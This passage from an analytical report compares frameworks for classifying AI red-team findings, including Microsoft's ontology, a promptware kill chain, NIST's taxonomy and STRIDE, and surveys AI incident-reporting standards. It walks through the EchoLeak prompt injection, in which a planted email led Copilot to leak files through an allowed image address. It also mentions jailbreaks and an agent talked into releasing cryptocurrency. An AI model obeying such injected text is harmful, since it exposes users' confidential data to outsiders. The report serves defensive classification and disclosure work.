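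The total also depends on what counts as persistence. In nine cases, including EchoLeak, the instructions persist only because they sit in an email, document or other stored item that the application may retrieve. If this did not count, five of these cases would have fewer than four stages and the total would drop to 17 of 36. That is still enough to support the main claim that many attacks involve more than an injected prompt and an immediate result.

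The sample is a weaker basis for claims about attackers in general. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent than simple ones. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations. One exception is a November 2024 attack in which someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, and it had only three stages. Three of the nine five-stage cases come from earlier work by Ben Nassi, one of the kill chain's four authors, and one of these three is the only case in the table with any reconnaissance. The table is good evidence of what is possible against current products, but not of how often criminals go through so many stages.

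### NIST's taxonomy: goals, access and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) defines common terms for attacks on machine learning. Its taxonomy covers all kinds of AI models, not only generative ones. It classifies attacks by the kind of learning involved, the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

In slides about the taxonomy, its co-author Vassilev lists four objectives an attacker might have. An availability breakdown stops people from using the model when they need it. An integrity violation makes the model give incorrect output. A privacy compromise reveals information that should stay secret. Misuse means deliberately getting around restrictions the owner has placed on a generative AI system.

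EchoLeak is mainly a privacy compromise. Vassilev's slides describe this objective as learning about the training data or the model's parameters, but EchoLeak exposed documents that Copilot had fetched while answering a question. The label therefore fits only if it also covers data that the system handles in use. Aim Labs compromised privacy through an integrity violation, by making Copilot write something its user had not asked for.

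To carry out the attack, the outsider needed only a way to place text where Copilot might read it. They could not send prompts to the victim's Copilot, change its model or alter its training data. Natanzi and Tang call someone in this position an external-content adversary. But Aim Labs presumably also had its own Copilot for testing its emails, and a criminal would need one too. A complete entry for access should therefore separate the access needed to develop the attack from the access needed to carry it out.

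The entry for knowledge explains why Aim Labs got the email retrieved by covering several everyday subjects in plain language. Ravia describes a more calculated method, which was to alter the email's text so that copies would match many different questions. That method required knowing how Copilot compares a question with a document, which Microsoft had not published. Unlike the ontology, NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the attacker's access and knowledge, which would help a product team judge how many people could carry out the attack.

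NIST's scheme is much less useful for repairing the product. It has no entry for the sequence of events or for the flaws in Copilot's filter and the Teams service. Two attacks with the same goal, access and knowledge would have the same classification even if they required different fixes.

### STRIDE: the security property that fails

STRIDE is much older than the other schemes. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999 to help developers find threats while designing a product. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, each violating a different security property.

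| Threat | Property it breaks | In EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: people and programs are who they claim to be | Arguable: the model treats an outsider's text like a request from the employee |
| Tampering | Integrity: nobody makes unauthorised changes | The attacker changes what Copilot writes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: people cannot plausibly deny what they did | Arguable: Copilot conceals the email's part in the answer, though server records may reveal it |
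| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the right people can read the data | The attacker receives confidential data |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | None |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: people can do only what they have permission to do | An outsider's email makes use of the employee's access to files |

Arguably, five of STRIDE's six threats apply to EchoLeak, so labelling the whole attack with STRIDE reveals little. STRIDE's users normally diagram a product's components and the data that passes between them, then consider the six threats at each point. This would have been more revealing for Copilot. For example, a developer considering information disclosure at the Teams service could have asked whether someone could use the service to send data to an outside address. The developer could have asked this before anyone had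 thought of EchoLeak, and without knowing much about language models.

STRIDE is harder to apply to the model itself, because it works best when a designer can say which inputs are allowed to do what. A diagram can show a boundary between the employee's question and the stranger's email, but the model does not reliably keep the two separate.

### Where the schemes disagree

The four schemes serve different purposes, so some of the gaps in the table below are deliberate.

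| | Microsoft's ontology | Promptware kill chain | NIST's taxonomy | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Recording a red team's findings | Finding stages at which to stop an attack | Classifying attacks on AI | Finding threats in a design |
| Who acts | An actor, hostile or benign | Assumes an attacker | Assumes an attacker and records the goal | No entry |
| Access and knowledge | No set place | The way in | Both | No entry |
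| Order of events | TTPs | The seven stages | Only the stage of the model's life | No entry |
| Flaw | Weakness | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Result | Impact | Actions on objective | The attacker's objective | The property that fails |

None of the four schemes has an entry for the employee whose data the attacker steals, or for how often the attack works. A company could combine the schemes, for example by using STRIDE for the design, the ontology for each finding, and NIST's categories to fill out the actor entry. It would then have to deal with places where the schemes use the same word differently or put the same act under different headings.

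The schemes differ most clearly on jailbreaking. Brodt and colleagues put it under privilege escalation, while Bullwinkel and colleagues put it under defense evasion in their record of the automated scam. Vassilev's definition of misuse covers getting around a model's restrictions, and misuse is an attacker's objective rather than a step in the attack. Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be either a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one.

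Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has no user accounts or administrator rights to take over. They use "privilege" to mean how readily the model uses abilities that its developers have trained or instructed it to hold back. The term makes sense when a jailbreak leads to more than text, such as an agent running a command it had refused to run. Defense evasion is a better label for the scam, because the jailbroken model gains no access to anything and only writes text that it would otherwise have withheld.

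In EchoLeak, by contrast, there was apparently no refusal to overcome, but an outsider used an email to exploit an employee's access to files, which is close to what security engineers have always meant by privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues' column for this stage combines the two meanings, and 33 of their 36 cases have an entry in it, so it does little to tell attacks apart. Recording separately whether the attacker overcame a refusal and whether they gained access to something new would be more informative.

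The schemes also disagree about when reconnaissance happens. In Lockheed Martin's original kill chain, attackers study the target before they break in. Brodt and colleagues put reconnaissance after entry, because they use the term for something the injected prompt does inside an unfamiliar application. The prompt can get the model to report which files, tools and memories are available, and the attack's next step can then depend on what the model reports.

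Their entry for EchoLeak is therefore "none", even though Aim Labs did extensive research beforehand. The team went through the list of addresses from which Copilot's page could load images, tried SharePoint, and eventually found the Teams service. Under ATT&CK or ATLAS, a tester could reasonably record at least some of this as reconnaissance. Both answers are correct by their own definitions, but merging the two sets of records would produce a meaningless count.

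The distinction matters to a product team because the defences differ. A company can do little to stop outsiders from studying a product that anyone can buy, but it has more control over what a prompt can expose once inside, since it can limit the tools and files visible to the model. A record would be clear under either scheme if it stated who gathered the information and whether this happened before or after the prompt got in.

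Of the four schemes, only the ontology has a place for a benign user. This matters even for stolen or leaked data, as a variation on EchoLeak shows. Suppose an employee asks Copilot to draft a reply to a customer. Copilot finds an unannounced price in an internal file and includes the price in the draft. The employee overlooks it and sends the email. Confidential information has reached an outsider, as in EchoLeak, but the customer did nothing wrong and the employee meant no harm.

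Under the ontology, the actor is the employee, the weakness is that Copilot does not check whether the recipient may see what it puts in a draft, and the impact is the disclosure. The kill chain does not apply because there is no malicious prompt, and NIST's taxonomy has no attacker to classify. STRIDE would at least cover the information disclosure, but not the ordinary request that led to it. Repairing the link filter and the Teams service would not prevent this leak.

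## Why security and safety findings share one format

A company suffers much the same loss whether an employee emails a customer an unannounced price or an attacker steals that price through EchoLeak, and Microsoft's ontology can record both cases. Microsoft also uses the ontology's five parts to describe findings with far less in common, such as an outdated video tool and a chatbot that responds badly to a distressed user.

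### The case for a common format

Microsoft's publications suggest several reasons for the shared format, though Microsoft does not set them out in one place. One team finds both security and safety failures and has to explain them to product teams, which need to compare them. Security staff already know terms such as "tactic" and "weakness". One attack can also involve both kinds of failure, so separate formats would split the evidence.

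The team had both security and safety findings to report, and Microsoft calls the ontology a "cohesive way" to communicate them. But the claim that one format communicates them better than two rests on the team's experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not compare the two approaches or report whether product teams fixed problems sooner with a single format.

A common format allows only some comparisons. A reader can see that the image attack and the automated scam both exploited weak safety training, but cannot tell which is more urgent, because the ontology does not record severity or likelihood.

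The point about vocabulary is easy to accept for security staff, who already know the terms. Microsoft describes the ontology as a way to model "the main components of a cyberattack" and aims the whitepaper's lessons at security professionals. However, some of the people who assess safety findings are psychologists, doctors or AI researchers. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts about reporting AI flaws for *FLARE-AI* and found that AI researchers knew less than software security experts about organisations such as MITRE. People without a security background therefore have to learn a new vocabulary when safety findings are described in security terms.

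The claim with the best evidence is that safety and security failures combine. Bryan told his 2024 audience that the two kinds of issue "often interlink" and that techniques for one can serve the other. In his example of a model with a memory, an attacker used a jailbreak to get the model to write code, which led to the theft of stored prompts. A safety team that saw only the jailbreak might have considered it minor, and a security team that saw only the code might not have known how the attacker got the model to write it. A single record shows the jailbreak, the code and the theft together.

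These examples show that failures can combine, but not how often they do. Bryan gives no count, and none of the whitepaper's five case studies lists both a security impact and a safety impact.

Sinha and colleagues argue more broadly for keeping the two fields together. They want organisations to treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, which already has rules for planning tests and disclosing flaws. They also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and reward programmes. Its supporters worry that following cybersecurity practice would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

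Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a flaw is in the AI or in the software around it, and will take the easiest way in. They add that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination. This reply works well for attacks such as EchoLeak, but it does not cover a user who asks for a picture of a boss and receives a stereotype, because there is no attacker. It is still practical to record that failure in the same format because the same product team may have to fix it.

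### Harms without a moment of attack

The scammer's email has an obvious sequence, from the hidden instruction to the malicious link. Some harms build up too slowly to have a clear sequence. Suppose a lonely person talks to a companion app every day for six months and gradually stops seeing friends. Each reply might be kind and harmless on its own. There is no initial access or exfiltration to record, and a tester can't reproduce the six months that led to the harm.

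Harms to society raise a similar problem. In the gender-bias case, the damage comes from many people seeing many images, yet the record describes one user's access to the model.

A defender of the ontology can reply that only its vocabulary comes from cyberattacks. The actor can be benign, the procedure can describe a conversation of several hundred messages, and the impact can be a harm to society. This reply holds for what a tester can observe. A red team could simulate long conversations and count how often the app discourages the user from seeing friends. But it could not observe the resulting isolation, so the impact entry would have to present it as a prediction.

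Following a suggestion from experts they consulted, Longpre and colleagues also include separate severity ratings in their form for harm to an individual user and harm to society. Excessive flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one user but a great deal across a whole society. A team could add both ratings to the ontology's impact entry without changing the other four parts.

Even with these additions, the ontology would fit some harms poorly. If many AI products together change how a profession hires and trains people, no single system is responsible and no procedure reproduces the change. Economists and sociologists can study the change, but it does not belong in a red team's finding.

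### Judgement and repeatability

Another difficulty with the common format, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, is that safety failures are often hard to repeat or explain, and people may disagree about whether the result is harmful. Traditional security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to rate for severity. It might therefore seem better to give safety findings their own format, with space for the number of attempts and the standard used to judge the result.

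But this contrast is mainly between conventional software and AI models, not between security and safety. An indirect prompt injection is a security attack, yet it can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Experts can also disagree about the severity of a security finding, as the two scores for EchoLeak show. And some safety failures happen every time, like the patient summary that omits an allergy because the model never receives the scanned letter.

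Security engineers cannot always repair the flaws they find either. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic across the internet. The protocol is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers respond to such problems by blocking particular attacks and adding layers of defence, much as they do with prompt injection.

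Security findings also need the extra entries when they depend on a model's behaviour or a tester's judgement. A separate safety format would leave the entries out of those findings.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, merely possessing the evidence may be illegal. A format with fields for the prompt and the output could lead a tester to break the law. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only one gave guidance on this. Their own form includes a question about such material at the start. Answering yes stops the ordinary report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

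### The critique in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*

Even a perfect format would be of limited use if red teams looked for the wrong problems. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, red teaming began as a critical-thinking exercise in which a team challenged the assumptions behind a plan. With generative AI, it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, usually after developers have built them. This narrower search misses failures that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact.

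The paper supports this complaint by citing Microsoft's whitepaper, in which Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn against testing a model in isolation. It proposes two main levels of red teaming. "Micro-level" red teaming tests the model for its limits, unusual cases and risks before release, while "macro-level" red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages of its life. The paper does not discuss the ontology, so the last column below is an interpretation of how well the ontology could record a problem at each stage.

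| Stage | Example of what the red team would examine | Fit with the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI at all | Poor: there is no system to test |
| Design | Whether people might rely on the system too much | Good, with a benign user as the actor |
| Data | Whether the training data underrepresents some groups | Good, as a weakness |
| Development | Whether someone could tamper with a software library | Good, with that person as the actor |
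| Deployment | Whether the system keeps partly working when an update fails | Partial: there may be no actor |
| Maintenance | Whether frequent false alarms hide real incidents | Partial: the weakness is in the organisation |
| Retirement | Whether old backups still contain sensitive data | Good, if someone could obtain them |

The paper adds a "meta-level" to connect this work, with six recommendations:

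1. Study the system as a whole, including how agents interact with people, each other and their environment.
2. Combine red teaming with other testing and evaluation, and look for long-term consequences as well as immediate outputs.
3. Set up a shared way to disclose flaws, with standard reports and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.
4. Use findings about the system to plan tests of the model, and findings about the model to reassess the system.
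5. Consider threats that emerge only when several components or agents interact.
6. Keep monitoring the system for changes in behaviour after release.

The long-term consequences in the second recommendation include effects on users' behaviour, society and the workforce. For the third recommendation, the paper suggests a centre that forwards reports according to their labels. For example, Meta could subscribe to every report labelled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those about cybersecurity.

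The paper argues for these proposals but does not test whether teams that follow them find more problems. It also concedes that its use of cybersecurity practices assumes "transferability that may not hold", because AI systems are probabilistic and closely tied to the people who use them. The same doubt applies to Microsoft's ontology.

The critique affects the ontology most at the inception stage. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a chatbot to tell patients about serious diagnoses. The best advice may be not to build it, but no tester can give steps to reproduce a failure in a product that does not exist. Microsoft could fairly answer that the ontology is for recording findings and that managers can get this advice in an ordinary memo. But a team that has to deliver its work as five-part records may stop offering advice that does not fit them.

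### Has anyone else adopted the ontology?

Bullwinkel and colleagues ask how red teams could standardise their practices so that organisations can communicate their methods and findings clearly. They consider the ontology a step in that direction but concede that individual frameworks are "often overly restrictive". They invite other teams to use the ontology in a modular way and to develop tools that make findings easier to summarise and track. Bryan was more confident in 2024, when one of his closing slides read, "We're driving industry standardization".

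There is no clear published evidence that any outside red team, research paper or standard has adopted or modified the ontology's five parts since January 2025. Companies may use them privately without outsiders knowing, since red teams rarely publish their internal reports. But Sinha and colleagues and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* both cite the whitepaper without using the ontology. The European standards organisation ETSI published its own *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) two months after the whitepaper, but the shared word "ontology" is not evidence that Microsoft influenced it.

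Other projects use the same public catalogues as the ontology. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests how well language models can attack AI systems, classifies its challenges using MITRE ATLAS and OWASP. Teams that use these catalogues share names for attacks but don't have to divide a finding into the same five parts.

Dheekonda co-wrote the whitepaper, but the platform that Dheekonda and colleagues later described uses a different format. Each finding has a severity rating, a score for how fully the model complied, the prompt and reply, the attack methods, labels from four outside schemes, and a link to the full conversation. These records give engineers much better evidence than the whitepaper's short procedures, but they have no separate entries for the actor, weakness or impact. The difference makes sense for an automated tool, which can save every message but cannot easily determine why a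 model failed or who would be harmed.

Wider adoption would help only if different teams filled in the ontology consistently. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test in which two teams independently recorded the same finding. The conflicting labels in their own record of the image attack give some reason to doubt that teams would be consistent.

Such a test would be fairly simple to run, but the results would need a correction for chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that two teams each label 70 of the same 100 findings "safety" and 30 "security", and that they agree on 80. Even if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 58, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A common measure called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

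(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because some of it would be expected by chance. Teams would probably agree less often on the weakness, because it can be recorded as anything from a precise code to a phrase as broad as "insufficient safety training".

### Standard reports for flaws and incidents

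Red teams write mainly for their own company's engineers, but outside researchers may need to alert several companies at once. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Four accepted only vulnerabilities. OpenAI had separate forms for harmful content and security flaws, and Google directed reports of content violations away from its vulnerability programme. These companies separate the findings that Microsoft's red team combines.

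This separation may help a company send each report to the right specialists, but it makes more work for a researcher whose finding concerns both security and safety. Poor communication between companies can also leave a known flaw unfixed. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models that had the same flaw.

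Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that people can report any kind of AI flaw on one form and choose to send the report to several organisations. Early in the form, reporters say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Their answers determine which later questions appear and sort the reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards.

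The definitions behind these categories support a shared format. Longpre and colleagues define both a hazard and a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers commonly use the term "hazard", and security professionals use "vulnerability". The form also collects several details that the ontology leaves out, including how common the flaw is, who it affects and what access an attacker would need.

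Reporters can disagree even on the two simple questions. One sample report describes someone extracting part of the internal data of OpenAI's models through the normal API, and classifies this as a flaw that has already caused real-world harm. Another reporter might answer that a researcher's test had shown a danger but harmed nobody, which would put the same finding in a different category.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had found. This exposed confusing terms and missing options, but it could not show whether two people would describe the same flaw in the same way. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

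International bodies have concentrated on incidents. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) gives countries a shared set of questions but lets them decide how to respond. The OECD drew 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29.

That framework is the basis for a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. A NIST presentation describes its content as a "minimally sufficient set of data elements" for an incident report. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents* limits the scope to incidents "that have occurred". ETSI published its own specification in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out a global framework, and *Part 2* (2026) defines a "common container".

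| Format | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ontology | Attacks and failures that a red team finds | Five parts |
| FLARE-AI | Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 required fields, up to 30 in total |
| OECD framework | AI incidents | 29 criteria |
| ISO/IEC 25870, draft | AI incidents that have occurred | A "minimally sufficient" set |

Most red-team findings would fall outside the ISO draft because the harm has not happened yet. If Microsoft's testers made a copilot leak fake data, they would have a finding but no incident. If a criminal later used the same method on a real company, whoever reported the incident could copy the descriptions of the system, technique and weakness from the testers' record. They would still need to add facts that no test can provide, such as when the theft happened and whose data the criminal took.

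People also disagree about how specialised incident reports should be. *Position* (2024) argues for a separate taxonomy of AI security incidents, because conventional reports lack the context to explain weaknesses specific to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting designs and policy goals. Some conflict is reasonable, because an engineer needs the exact prompt and model version, while a regulator may care more about the number of victims and whether the harm is spreading.

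Standard entries also do not determine what a government should do with a report. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. They propose a common set that would still let each country respond under its own laws.

Those laws may treat security and safety separately even when a company's red team does not. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the EU intends to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework. Financial firms, however, already have to report major computer incidents under a separate law. Under the draft guidance, they would also have to report an incident under the AI Act only if it involved fundamental rights, as when an AI system discriminates between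 loan applicants. If an attacker manipulated a bank's loan model so that it rejected applicants from one ethnic group, the bank might have to report the same event under both laws. A single internal record covering both the attack and the people it harmed would help the bank keep the two reports consistent.
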